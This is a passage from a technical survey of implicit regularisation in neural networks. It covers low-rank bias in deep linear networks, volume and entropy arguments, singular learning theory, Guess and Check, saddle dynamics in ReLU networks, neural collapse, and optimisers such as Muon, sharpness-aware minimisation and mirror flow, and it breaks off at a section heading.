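A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small step, and the length can depend on where the step begins. When the layers are balanced, the product matrix W follows steepest descent under such a metric. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, interpret the length of a small change in W as the shortest distance that balanced weights must move to produce it.

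With two layers, raising a singular value of W from 0 to 0.01 means raising the matching singular value of each layer from 0 to 0.1, which moves the weights a distance of about 0.14. Raising a singular value of W from 1 to 1.01 moves them only about 0.007. The weights therefore move 20 times as far for the same change near zero, so a region of nearly low-rank matrices has more volume, measured by this distance, than the entries of W suggest.

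The exact formula, for d×d matrices and N layers, gives the singular values a volume density proportional to

(σ₁σ₂···σ_d)^(−(N−1)/N) · ∏ (σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N)), for i < j.

The first factor goes to infinity as any singular value goes to zero. (Menon and Yu reprint the formula with the opposite sign in this exponent, which would make the density go to zero instead, but their own metric gives the sign shown here.) On its own, the first factor makes the volume uniform in the N-th root of a singular value. For a singular value between 0 and 1, 0.1% of the volume then lies below 0.001 with one layer, 3% with two and 50% with ten.

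One can apply the formula to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, t). At depth 2, the volume density over its exact fits is proportional to

1 / (√|t − 4| · nuclear norm),

which is infinite at the rank-one completion, t = 4. But an infinite density need not contain most of the volume. Integrating it shows that only about 7% lies within 0.1 of t = 4, and about 23% within 1. Gradient flow from a vanishing start reaches 4 for almost every random start, so it does not choose fits in proportion to this volume. In the limit of infinite depth, the volume near t = 4 is itself infinite, and the two predictions agree.

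### Simulations of high volume

*Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* gives evidence from simulations but does not prove that volume determines the outcome. In the main example, the known entries were the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix, about 0.59 and 1.45. About 3,000 runs at each of several depths ended mostly near matrices of rank one. The results clustered most where the two hidden entries were equal or nearly equal, at about ±0.92, which is also where the volume density rises fastest. Rank alone cannot explain this clustering, because infinitely many completions have rank one.

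In another test, every run started at rank one and so ended at rank one. Volume then favours the smallest singular value, and the 1,072 runs clustered near it. However, the rank-one matrix with the smallest singular value also has the smallest nuclear and Frobenius norms, so this test can separate the effect of volume from that of rank, but not from that of norm.

A 3×3 example has the same weakness. Its six known entries allow a two-parameter family of rank-two completions, and most of 500 runs ended near the same one. The volume around that matrix was several orders of magnitude greater than around 24 randomly chosen alternatives. But the matrix's three missing entries are all below 2 in absolute value, while two of the three in each alternative came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. A preference for small matrices could have produced the same ranking. Cohen, Menon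 and Veraszto also chose the matrix from the cluster of outcomes, and acknowledge that other points might have more volume around them.

Volume does not predict the outcome of training in Razin and Cohen's counterexample to explaining implicit regularisation by norms. At depth 2, the volume density over the matrices that fit the data exactly is proportional to 1/√(x² + 4), where x is the missing entry, so it is greatest at x = 0. Yet training from a balanced initialisation with positive determinant drives x to infinity. A volume argument could predict this only by counting just the matrices that training can reach, and finding those requires an analysis of training.

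### How many weight settings give the same matrix

Volume can also mean how many weight settings produce one particular matrix. For two balanced 2×2 layers with a given product W, rotating the hidden units changes neither W nor the balance. The resulting weight settings form two circles, each of length 2π√(2(σ₁ + σ₂)). The circles are longer when the nuclear norm, σ₁ + σ₂, is larger, because the weights being rotated are larger.

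Menon and Yu calculated this volume for any depth and any square matrix of full rank. Its logarithm, which they call the Boltzmann entropy by analogy with physics, is

S(W) = constant + ½ Σ log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) / (σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))], over pairs i < j.

Suppose small random noise keeps moving the weights among the settings that compute the same W. On average, the noise pushes W towards higher entropy, so training descends the free energy F(W) = ℓ(W) − S(W)/β instead of the loss alone, where β is large when the noise is weak. Menon and Yu conjecture that the minimisers of F, in the limit of vanishing noise, are the solutions that gradient descent reaches when many matrices minimise the loss. In *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, Menon (2024) suggests that rounding errors might supply the noise, but says that no rigorous results support this.

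Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, found the minimisers for losses that depend only on the singular values, under a convexity condition. All the singular values are equal at the minimum. For the loss ½‖W‖², with the Frobenius norm, each one is

√((d − 1)(1 − 1/N) / (2β)).

With two layers, 2×2 matrices and β = 25, both singular values at the minimum are 0.1, whereas without the noise the minimum would be the zero matrix. Equal singular values give the highest possible effective rank, so in these problems the entropy works against low rank.

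This theorem does not cover matrix completion, because the loss there depends on individual entries. Chen and colleagues leave that case open, but the missing-entry example shows a difficulty. At depth 2, the matrix's entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of its nuclear norm. As t goes to infinity, the matrix still fits the known entries perfectly while its entropy grows without bound, so the free energy has no minimum, however weak the noise. To predict a value for t, the conjecture would need a limit on the size of W or a restriction to what training can reach in a given time.

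### How fast volume shrinks near a solution

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks how the volume around the best solutions changes as the standard of fit becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss, over all possible data, is within ε of the minimum. As Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain, for small ε it follows

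V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a smaller λ means that more volume survives. If the loss curves upwards in every direction around one isolated minimum, λ is half the number of weights.

The two-weight network has more volume than that rule suggests. The share of draws with |vw| below δ is δ(1 + log(1/δ)), and for these draws the loss ½(vw)² is below ½δ². This gives λ = ½ and m = 2, while the rule would give λ = 1, half the number of weights. If the target is 0.5 instead of 0, λ is still ½ but m is 1. The target 0 has about 8 times the volume of the target 0.5 when vw must be within 0.01 of the target, and about 15 times when it must be within 0.0001.

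Deep linear networks are among the few models whose learning coefficients mathematicians know exactly. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for any number of layers with any widths. For a 10×10 target and hidden layers of width 10, without bias terms, it gives these values of λ:

| Rank of the target | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
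|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 36.5 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With one layer, every target has the same λ. Adding layers lowers λ for low-rank targets and leaves it unchanged for full-rank ones. For a rank-one target of this size, layers beyond the ninth don't lower it further.

A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. For a large number of examples n, the expected excess error of this average is approximately λ/n. For a rank-one target, ten layers reduce this error from 50/n to 32/n. A network with one hidden unit, which can represent only matrices of rank at most one, would have λ = 9.5. In this setting, the preference for low rank that comes with depth thus reduces the error much less than knowing the rank in advance would.

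### From Bayesian averages to gradient descent

Applying this theory to gradient descent would require a proof that training ends in each region with about the probability that Bayesian weighting assigns to it. There is no general reason to expect this of plain gradient flow. The starting point determines the path, which stops at the first exact fit it reaches, regardless of the volume around other fits. The relevant volume would be that of the starting points that lead to a solution, which can differ greatly from the volume of good weights near that solution.

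Adding noise could in principle make gradient descent visit weight settings in the Bayesian proportions. Langevin methods add Gaussian noise to each gradient step, scaled so that this should happen. But Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing guarantees for these methods do not cover deep linear networks. Most of the guarantees require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with the size of the weights. With N layers and squared loss, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so even with two layers the gradient can grow like the cube of the weights. They cite an earlier result showing that the basic Langevin method diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

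Near a solution, these methods work much better than the theory can explain. Furman and Lau ran a noisy-gradient sampler near known solutions of randomly generated deep linear networks, and its estimates of λ agreed with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million weights. This shows that a sampler started at a solution can measure the volume around it, but not that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

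Without weight decay, the noise of ordinary stochastic gradient descent vanishes at an exact fit, so nothing keeps moving the parameters towards regions of greater volume. The Bayesian formulas also describe what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas implicit regularisation matters most when there are too few examples to determine the answer.

### Guess and Check in wide networks

A direct test of the volume hypothesis removes gradient descent. Guess and Check draws all the weights from the prior and redraws them until the training loss is below a chosen threshold. The resulting weights are a random sample from the weight settings that fit.

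Alexander and colleagues analysed this procedure for matrix sensing. They computed prediction error only on measurements perpendicular to all the training measurements, since the data already determine the rest. They compared networks of different widths and depths, all wide enough to represent any matrix.

Their first theorem fixes the depth and the training threshold and lets the width grow. The weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the layer. As the width grows, the accepted draws become no better at prediction than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference in the probability of predicting well is at most a constant divided by the square root of the width.

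The proof relies on how the product of random weight matrices, W, behaves as the network widens. In a two-layer network of width k, each entry of W is a sum of k small random terms, and as k grows the entries approach independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. The components of such a matrix along perpendicular measurements are independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about measurements perpendicular to them. With rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), two very wide layers and standard Gaussian weights scaled in this way, the accepted values of the missing entry have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 0.7. The rank-one value, 4, is more than five standard deviations away.

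Gradient descent can succeed where Guess and Check fails. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network, started from very small random weights, recovers the hidden matrix when the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is provably necessary for good predictions in such cases. The proof shows only that it does better than Guess and Check. Minimising the nuclear norm can also recover the hidden matrix from suitable measurements, without gradient descent on a deep network.

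The two procedures also use weights of very different scales. The theorem for gradient descent requires a starting variance that falls at least as fast as k^(−13.5), while the prior for Guess and Check keeps a fixed scale. If the width were fixed and the Gaussian weights had equal variance shrinking towards zero, almost all accepted draws would have nearly the smallest sum of squared weights that fits the data, because larger weights are exponentially less likely. This sum is the weight decay penalty of the previous section. For the missing entry, Guess and Check would then predict about 1 with two layers and 4 with three. The experiment is infeasible because, with two layers and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of a good fit is around 10⁻¹⁷⁴.

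So the result for wide networks does not rule out a bias from volume under some priors. It also leaves open whether a stricter training threshold could restore good predictions at each width, which Alexander and colleagues rule out only under stronger assumptions.

### Guess and Check in deep networks

Their second theorem shows the opposite for depth. It applies to linear networks with fixed width and Gaussian weights, and requires the hidden matrix to have rank one and Frobenius norm 1. As depth N increases, the probability that an accepted draw's prediction error exceeds a constant times the training threshold falls at least as fast as 1/N. With a small threshold and enough layers, Guess and Check therefore recovers the hidden matrix almost perfectly.

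The argument has two steps. A product of many random Gaussian layers is close to rank one with high probability, as in the calculation for 2×2 layers. The measurements then have to identify which rank-one matrix it is. For this, the theorem assumes that for some δ below 1 and every matrix M of rank at most two,

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ Σ ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖².

If W and the hidden matrix W* both have rank one, their difference has rank at most two. When W nearly fits the measurements, the sum for M = W − W* is small, so W must be close to W* by the left-hand inequality.

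Both steps are necessary. Low rank alone can leave the hidden entries undetermined, as in the examples where only the diagonal is known. Matrix completion in general does not satisfy the assumption, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden has rank one, but its measurements are all zero.

The prior also includes a normalisation that the theorem for width does not use. After each draw, Alexander and colleagues rescale the layers so that the product matrix has norm 1. Without this step, the product would shrink towards zero or grow towards infinity as layers are added, and fits would become extremely rare, as in the table of random weights. They compare the rescaling to the normalisation methods that keep signals at a steady size in practical deep networks. But it also gives every draw the same norm as the hidden matrix before any data are used. The theorem for this prior therefore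 shows that volume can supply the right rank and direction when the right size is already known.

### Small experiments and an older disagreement

Alexander and colleagues compared Guess and Check with gradient descent on 5×5 matrices of rank one and norm 1, using 15 measurements. Each result was the median of eight trials. At depth 2, Guess and Check predicted worse as the width grew, until it was no better than a random draw made without using the data. Gradient descent from a small initialization predicted well at every width.

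The other experiment used a width of 5, depths of up to 10 and the normalised prior for Guess and Check. Guess and Check's predictions improved with depth and approached those of gradient descent, which again did well at every depth. At this width, each extra layer lowers the second singular value relative to the first by about 13% in the long run, so the improvement should be gradual. Replacing the linear network with one that uses tanh, a smooth nonlinear function, gave the same pattern in both experiments.

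The problems had to be small because Guess and Check quickly becomes impractical. If a random draw had a one in ten chance of matching each of 15 measurements, and these chances were independent, a single success would take about 10¹⁵ draws. Depth was limited to ten layers because vanishing gradients made gradient descent too slow beyond that. The experiments therefore confirm the direction of both effects, but not how large they would be in networks of practical size.

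Alexander and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with ordinary neural networks, which gave conflicting answers. Chiang and co-authors found that Guess and Check predicted about as well as gradient descent, and that greater width improved it. Peleg and Hein argued that confounding factors had affected those experiments. In their own tests, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and greater width improved only gradient descent. Greater depth made both procedures worse. The theorems for linear networks agree with Peleg and Hein's results about width but favour the opposite conclusion about depth, though Peleg and Hein suspected that confounding factors might explain their depth result.

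## Nonlinear networks and other optimisers

The low-rank theorems describe the product matrix, which exists because a deep linear network computes a linear map. Practical networks apply a nonlinear function between their layers, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many people also train them with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Either change can violate an assumption of the earlier proofs.

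### Several meanings of rank

The rank of a linear map is both the smallest number of hidden units that can compute it and the smallest number of intermediate values that determine its output. For a nonlinear function these two numbers can differ, so researchers have proposed several substitutes for rank.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, count the effective units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) that a function needs. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use the bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k for which the function can be split into a piecewise linear map from the input to k numbers and another from those numbers to the output. Other work measures the rank of individual weight matrices.

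The table gives the smallest possible values for a two-layer ReLU network.

| Function of (x₁, x₂) | Rank of first layer | Hidden units | Bottleneck rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The pair relu(x₁), relu(x₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A function with one output never has a bottleneck rank above 1, because the output can serve as the intermediate number. The number of units can also differ from the ordinary rank of a linear function. For example, a single convolutional kernel can compute the identity map, which has full rank. A theorem that training favours few units or low-rank weights therefore does not by itself show that training favours low-rank functions.

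### Networks that multiply

For one family of nonlinear networks, the direct counterpart of the product matrix is a tensor, an array with any number of dimensions. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of outer products of vectors that add up to it. For a matrix, this is the ordinary rank.

Suppose an input has N parts, such as patches of an image. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the features in each part and multiplies the N results, and the network adds up the units' outputs. The network computes a nonlinear function of the whole input, and the coefficients of that function form a tensor whose rank is at most the number of hidden units. If each part can take d values, each with its own weight, every entry of the tensor is the output for one possible input. Learning from examples then means completing a tensor from some of its entries.

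Suppose a 2×2×2 tensor has four known entries, with 1 at (1, 1, 1) and 2 at (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The only rank-one tensor that fits them is the outer product of three copies of (1, 2), which fills the missing entries with 4, 4, 4 and 8. Training the entries directly from zero would leave all four missing entries at 0.

Razin and Cohen found in experiments that gradient descent on such a factorisation tends to reach low-rank tensors, even without a limit on the rank. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021) gave a theory of this in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*. Its main step shows that if one unit's N weight vectors have equal lengths, the size of their outer product follows the growth law for singular values, with the number of dimensions in place of the depth. With three or more dimensions, a larger unit therefore grows faster than a smaller one even when both receive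 the same push. As with matrices, the units separate clearly in size only when the initialisation is small.

Razin also extended the theory to deeper convolutional networks of this type, using a hierarchical version of tensor rank. Low hierarchical rank means the function depends only weakly on interactions between distant parts of the input. Razin therefore designed a penalty to counteract the implicit bias, which improved convolutional networks on tasks with long-range interactions. But the theorems require units that multiply their inputs, so they do not cover ReLU networks.

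### One unit at a time

Zhang and colleagues looked for a mechanism that many architectures share. They proved two facts about networks that add up their units' contributions, a class that includes fully connected, convolutional and attention networks.

If a small network has a stationary point, a wider network has one that computes the same function. One can construct it by splitting a unit into two copies and dividing its outgoing weight between them. In many architectures, one can instead add a unit with zero weights.

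Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so gradient flow keeps them equal. In a ReLU network without biases, units whose weights are positive multiples of each other also stay that way, and in a linear network any linear dependence between units persists. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for part of training. These results don't require small initial weights, but they also don't establish that an ordinary training run comes near these special weight configurations.

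Zhang and colleagues analysed the early training of two-layer networks in which each unit is linear in its incoming weights, including linear convolutional networks. From a small random start, the weights line up with the strongest input–output correlation, as they do in matrix factorisation, so the network at first behaves as if it had one unit. As in matrix factorisation, how clearly the stages of training separate depends on the gap between the two largest singular values.

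Units that are quadratic in their incoming weights, which include linear attention heads, separate for another reason. They grow roughly as dw/dt = w², whose solution is w(t) = 1/(1/w(0) − t). A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at t = 49, when a unit that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.0196. The random initialisation therefore determines which unit becomes active first, even if the data affect both units in the same way.

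In the simulations, small linear, ReLU, convolutional, quadratic and attention networks each paused at a solution that one unit could express before reaching one that needed two. Zhang and colleagues support the full sequence of stages with heuristic arguments, not a proof.

Kumar and Haupt studied later saddles at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights, in networks whose output scales with a power of the weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, during which the small weights remain small but settle into a fixed direction. They observed the move to another saddle, with more active neurons, only in experiments.

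Training need not proceed from simple internal features to complicated ones. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied sparse parity, where the target is the product of k unknown inputs out of D, each equal to 1 or −1. Once the relevant inputs are known, about k neurons can represent the target. Finding those inputs from gradients with errors of size τ requires an initial set of features whose diversity grows like D^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors. Their model of training is more general than gradient descent, and the result concerns the features needed to find a solution rather than the complexity of the final function.

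### Leaving the origin in deep networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, give an exact scaling law for the first plateau. Their networks are fully connected, have any number of layers and one output, and use a smooth activation σ with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope there, such as tanh. The first r layers start at size ε and the others at ordinary size. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the time needed to leave the plateau is proportional to the following quantities, where Γ is the length of the average of yx over inputs x and targets y:

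| Number of small layers | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ |
| 2 | log(1/ε)/Γ |
| 3 or more | ε^(−(r−2))/Γ |

If four layers start small, dividing ε by 10 makes the wait 100 times as long, whether the network has four layers or twenty in total. The wait scales with the same powers of ε in deep linear networks where every layer starts small.

The proof replaces the exact conservation law behind balance with an approximate one. The difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. This is zero when the activation σ is linear. For tanh it is about −⅔z³, which is smaller than one millionth in magnitude at z = 0.01. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the network leaves the origin.

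The theory also limits the analogy with staged learning. Near the origin the network is almost linear, and with one output it responds only to the direction given by the average of yx. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, they therefore all begin to grow from the saddle together, in fixed proportions, rather than one after another. The law also requires Γ > 0, so it does not apply to the target y = x² with inputs symmetric about zero, or to the sparse parities above with k ≥ 2, because the average of yx is zero in both cases.

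ReLU networks need a different argument because the ReLU has a corner at zero. Bantzis and colleagues studied deep ReLU networks with small Gaussian starts, whose weights grow along an "escape direction" as they leave the origin. For the fastest such direction, they proved that later layers are close to rank one. The share of layer ℓ's squared singular values outside the largest is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c),

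where c depends on the data and ℓ must exceed c². The guarantee is weak at practical depths. Even with c = 1, it brings the share below 0.1 only after about 6,600 layers. The theorem also does not show that training finds the fastest direction.

Bantzis and colleagues give a data set for which the fastest escape direction from the origin has rank two in the first layer and rank one in the later layers, whereas deep linear networks leave the origin with every layer close to rank one. They conclude that bottleneck rank suits ReLU networks better than the rank of each layer, and conjecture that bottleneck rank increases from one saddle to the next. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier experiments in which residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers had stepwise loss curves at some initialisation scales. These results support staged learning in practical architectures, but they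 don't support any particular definition of rank.

### One neuron without a regulariser

Even for a single ReLU neuron, there is no one function that training always minimises. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) trained relu(w·x) by gradient flow from w = 0, taking the ReLU's slope at zero to be positive.

One of their problems has inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For every positive γ, the weight vectors that fit the data exactly are (5, −1, s) with s at most 1, because the ReLU maps any negative pre-activation on the third input to the correct output, 0. Training ends at about s = −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5. If training always minimised some function R(w), all three endpoints would minimise R over the same set, so R would be equal at all three.

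Vardi and Shamir extended the argument to prove that any such R is constant on all non-zero weights. The endpoint depends on when each example stops affecting training. The third input produces a positive output at first, so its error pushes s down. Once the output reaches zero, the error no longer affects s, which then stays fixed.

The norm of the solution may not be the smallest possible, but it is never more than twice the smallest. In the example with γ = 5, the norm is 5.103, while the smallest possible is 5.099. If the activation is strictly increasing, training finds the exact fit closest to the starting point, by the same span argument as in linear regression.

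Vardi and Shamir also studied a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and an output weight. There, a function of the weights can capture only the balance between the two layers. Neither result rules out an R that depends on the data. A network of width one also cannot show whether gradient descent favours low-rank weights.

### Two neurons that avoid low rank

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, tested for low rank in the smallest network where the question makes sense. It has two layers of 2×2 weights with a ReLU between them, and it must map two unit inputs to two linearly independent unit targets. Fitting those targets requires a second layer of rank two, so only the first layer can have low rank.

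If the two inputs point in different directions, a first layer of rank one can always fit the data. Its two neurons have opposite weights, w and −w, and each is active on one input. But Timor and colleagues proved that if the inputs are between 90° and 180° apart and all the weights start small enough, every exact fit gradient flow reaches has a first layer of rank two.

Once a neuron is active on only one input, its gradient is a multiple of that input, so its weights turn towards that input. If the weights start very small, each of the two neurons can end up pointing almost exactly at the input it is active on. Since the inputs are less than 180° apart, the neurons do not point in opposite directions. When the inputs are 120° apart, this solution has a stable rank of 1.33, and at 90° it would have a stable rank of 2.

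The higher-rank solution has the smaller norm. Each of its neurons points at its own input, and its squared weights sum to 4. For fits with opposite neurons, the smallest possible sum is 4/sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the inputs, or 4.62 at 120°. In Razin and Cohen's counterexample for linear networks, training moved towards low rank while every norm grew. Here training can instead reach the solution with the smaller norm and higher rank.

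Timor and colleagues also proved that, when the second layer starts at zero, the first layer stays well away from rank one with a probability of at least 2(θ/360°)², which lies between ⅛ and ½. In their experiment, the inputs were about 90.6° apart and every neuron's weights started at length 0.0001. Of 288 runs, 79 fitted the data, and none of those had a first layer close to rank one. The result is strong evidence against a universal preference for low-rank weights, but it does not contradict a preference for few units, since the fit with opposite neurons also uses two units.

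### When depth restores low rank

Timor and colleagues proved a positive result for deep ReLU networks that fit their data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Suppose a network with k layers, each of Frobenius norm at most B, already fits the data, and that all targets are non-negative, with at least one target of 1 or more on an input of length at most 1. In the smallest-norm network with K > k layers, the average ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm is at least

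(1/B)^(k/K).

This ratio is 1 only for a matrix of rank one. With k = 2 and B = 4, the bound is 0.5 for 4 layers, 0.87 for 20 and 0.97 for 100. The bound rises with depth because the network has only one output, and each extra layer can carry its value forward through a single neuron. The average can therefore be close to 1 even if the first few layers, which do the main computation, have high rank.

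The theorem assumes the smallest-norm solution instead of proving that training reaches it. Weight decay encourages that solution, but Vardi and Shamir show why one cannot assume it for squared loss without a penalty. For classification with exponential or logistic loss, Timor and colleagues prove a similar bound for the widest-margin solution, with a limit of 1/√2 instead of 1. The limit is lower because the extra layers need two neurons to carry both positive and negative outputs through ReLUs. Training may not reach the widest-margin solution either, since the general theorem for such networks, as Vardi notes, guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem.

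Experiments on larger networks fit the idea that trained weights are often nearly low-rank. Timor and colleagues cite several compression studies in which replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduced accuracy only slightly. Those studies do not show whether any low-rank structure came from gradient descent, the data or some other part of training.

### Neural collapse against low rank

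Classifiers with many classes often end training in a state called neural collapse. The features of all examples in a class become nearly identical, and the class averages spread out at equal angles. With K classes, this arrangement has rank K − 1. If depth favours the lowest possible rank, deep classifiers should end training in a different arrangement, with rank below K − 1.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied this conflict without weight decay. They treat the features of each example as free parameters and pass them through L trainable weight matrices. This model represents a very flexible network followed by several linear layers, and is equivalent to a deep linear network with perpendicular inputs. The loss is cross-entropy, the multiclass version of logistic loss.

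Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution of the corresponding margin problem for L = 2 with at least six classes, or for L ≥ 3 with at least four. It is still a local optimum, so training can end there.

Low-rank matrices have an advantage because their products shrink less. If every layer has norm 1 and r equal singular values, each singular value is 1/√r, which is larger when r is small. An arrangement of rank r therefore has outputs ((K − 1)/r)^(L/2) times as large as those under collapse, or about 20 times as large for ten classes, rank two and L = 4. The larger outputs can widen the margins even though the classes are closer in angle.

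Garrod and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement within a family of symmetric solutions has rank two. The classes then lie at the corners of a regular polygon. With ten classes, neighbours are 36° apart, compared with about 96° under neural collapse.

The early dynamics also favour low rank when the layers start aligned, but large random layers have the opposite effect. Garrod and colleagues proved that sufficient width drives early training towards collapse, which may explain why practical networks often reach it. In their experiments with ten classes, the final effective rank fell as depth increased. Depth therefore creates a bias towards low rank in this model, but width and the starting point can determine whether training follows that bias.

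### Muon and equal growth

The growth law depends on gradient descent using the size of each part of the gradient. Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for language models, largely removes these sizes. It replaces the update for each weight matrix, USVᵀ in singular value decomposition, with approximately UVᵀ, so that every singular direction moves at the same speed.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, this version learns all the singular values together. If the target is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, each layer's singular values grow like t, so the product's grow like t². Both reach 1 at t = 1, and the larger reaches 2 at t = 1.41. Gradient descent learned them one after the other. Both methods reach the same final matrix here because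 every entry of the target is known.

When entries are missing, the final matrix can also depend on the optimiser. If the earlier matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) is trained as a single layer from zero, ordinary gradient descent leaves the missing entry at 0. Under the simplified Muon rule with very small steps, the two diagonal entries change at equal and opposite rates, so the missing entry ends at −1. Both singular values are then √5, which gives the highest possible effective rank.

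A larger experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a purely linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations on only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs, with the same task for every pair. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learned a shared hidden layer of approximate rank 4 and answered correctly for the unseen pairs. With simplified Muon, it also fitted the training pairs, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and it failed on the unseen pairs.

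They also tested the full Muon on a convolutional network, using training images that contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel that revealed the label. Stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the digit for longer, while Muon began using both features earlier. When the pixel was brighter, the advantage reversed, because gradient descent learned the pixel first. In a small two-layer transformer, only the model trained with stochastic gradient descent generalised to related new data.

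For linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that simplified Muon learns all the heads at once, while gradient descent learns them one by one. These proofs and toy experiments both show that Muon weakens staged learning. Muon is practical enough to use in large models such as DeepSeek-V4, but its use there does not measure this effect.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, with the aim of finding flat minima. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) compared two versions that choose this point differently, using diagonal linear networks with logistic loss. With one layer, both versions converge to the same widest-margin classifier as gradient descent.

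With two layers and the single training example (1, 2), gradient descent converges to the direction (0, 1), which uses only the larger feature. The version that perturbs every weight by a fixed distance ρ can give a different result. If both layers start at the same positive weight w for a feature of size μ, the perturbed weight is w − ρ and w changes in proportion to μ(w − ρ), so weights above ρ grow and weights below it shrink. With ρ = 1, starting at 1.5 for the smaller feature and 0.5 for the larger therefore leads to the direction (1, 0). If the weights for both features start below ρ, the model returns to zero, so a vanishing start, which produced sparse solutions under gradient descent, prevents learning here.

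The other version moves a total distance ρ along the normalised gradient. Moon and colleagues proved that it ends in the same direction as gradient descent if the loss goes to zero, but the order of learning can change. Let n be the square root of 2Σμⱼ²wⱼ², a measure of the gradient's size. The relative growth rate of each weight is proportional to μⱼ − ρμⱼ²/n. For features of size 1 and 2, the weight on the smaller feature grows faster while n is below 3ρ, and the weight on the larger one grows faster afterwards. If training stops early, the model can therefore rely on the feature it would not use under gradient descent. Moon and colleagues also saw these effects in experiments with several training points and on real data.

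### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes how training measures distance between weights. It chooses a convex function R and follows

d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇φ(θ),

where φ is the training loss. Setting R to half the squared norm gives gradient flow. Woodworth and colleagues' diagonal network provides another case. Gradient flow on its weights moves the coefficients xᵢ by a mirror flow in which the derivative of R is arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²). Adding a layer can thus have exactly the same effect on the learned function as changing the optimiser.

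Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, applied mirror flow to the weights of deep ReLU and linear classifiers. They proved that if the loss is exponential and the run has already classified all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of a margin problem. The norm in that problem depends on R, the function that defines the mirror flow. The norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values when the derivative of R is arcsinh, and a sum of higher powers for some other choices of R.

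This changes the final solution. In Jacobs and Montúfar's experiments with a small two-layer network, the arcsinh version concentrated the weights in a few neurons, while a version based on third powers kept all the active neurons in use. Gradient descent also spread the weights across many neurons. Experiments on standard vision tasks also supported the theory.

Convergence to the limit can be very slow. Two choices of R can lead to the same margin problem, but one can take exponentially longer than the other to approach its solution, because R takes its limiting shape only once the weights are large.

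## When a preference for low rank leads to good predictions

Discussions of implicit regularisation often conflate three claims: that training tends towards low rank, that low-rank solutions predict well on a given task, and that they predict well in general. The previous sections examined the first claim. Theorems connect the tendency towards low rank to good predictions when the correct answer has low rank and the data meet a further condition. The third claim is false, and there is a counterexample with a 2×2 matrix.

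Prediction is easy to define in matrix problems. For matrix completion, Razin and Cohen treat the visible entries as the training set and the average error on the hidden entries as the test error. In matrix sensing, each measurement matrix Aᵢ is an input and the number bᵢ is its label.

### Measurements that allow only one low-rank answer

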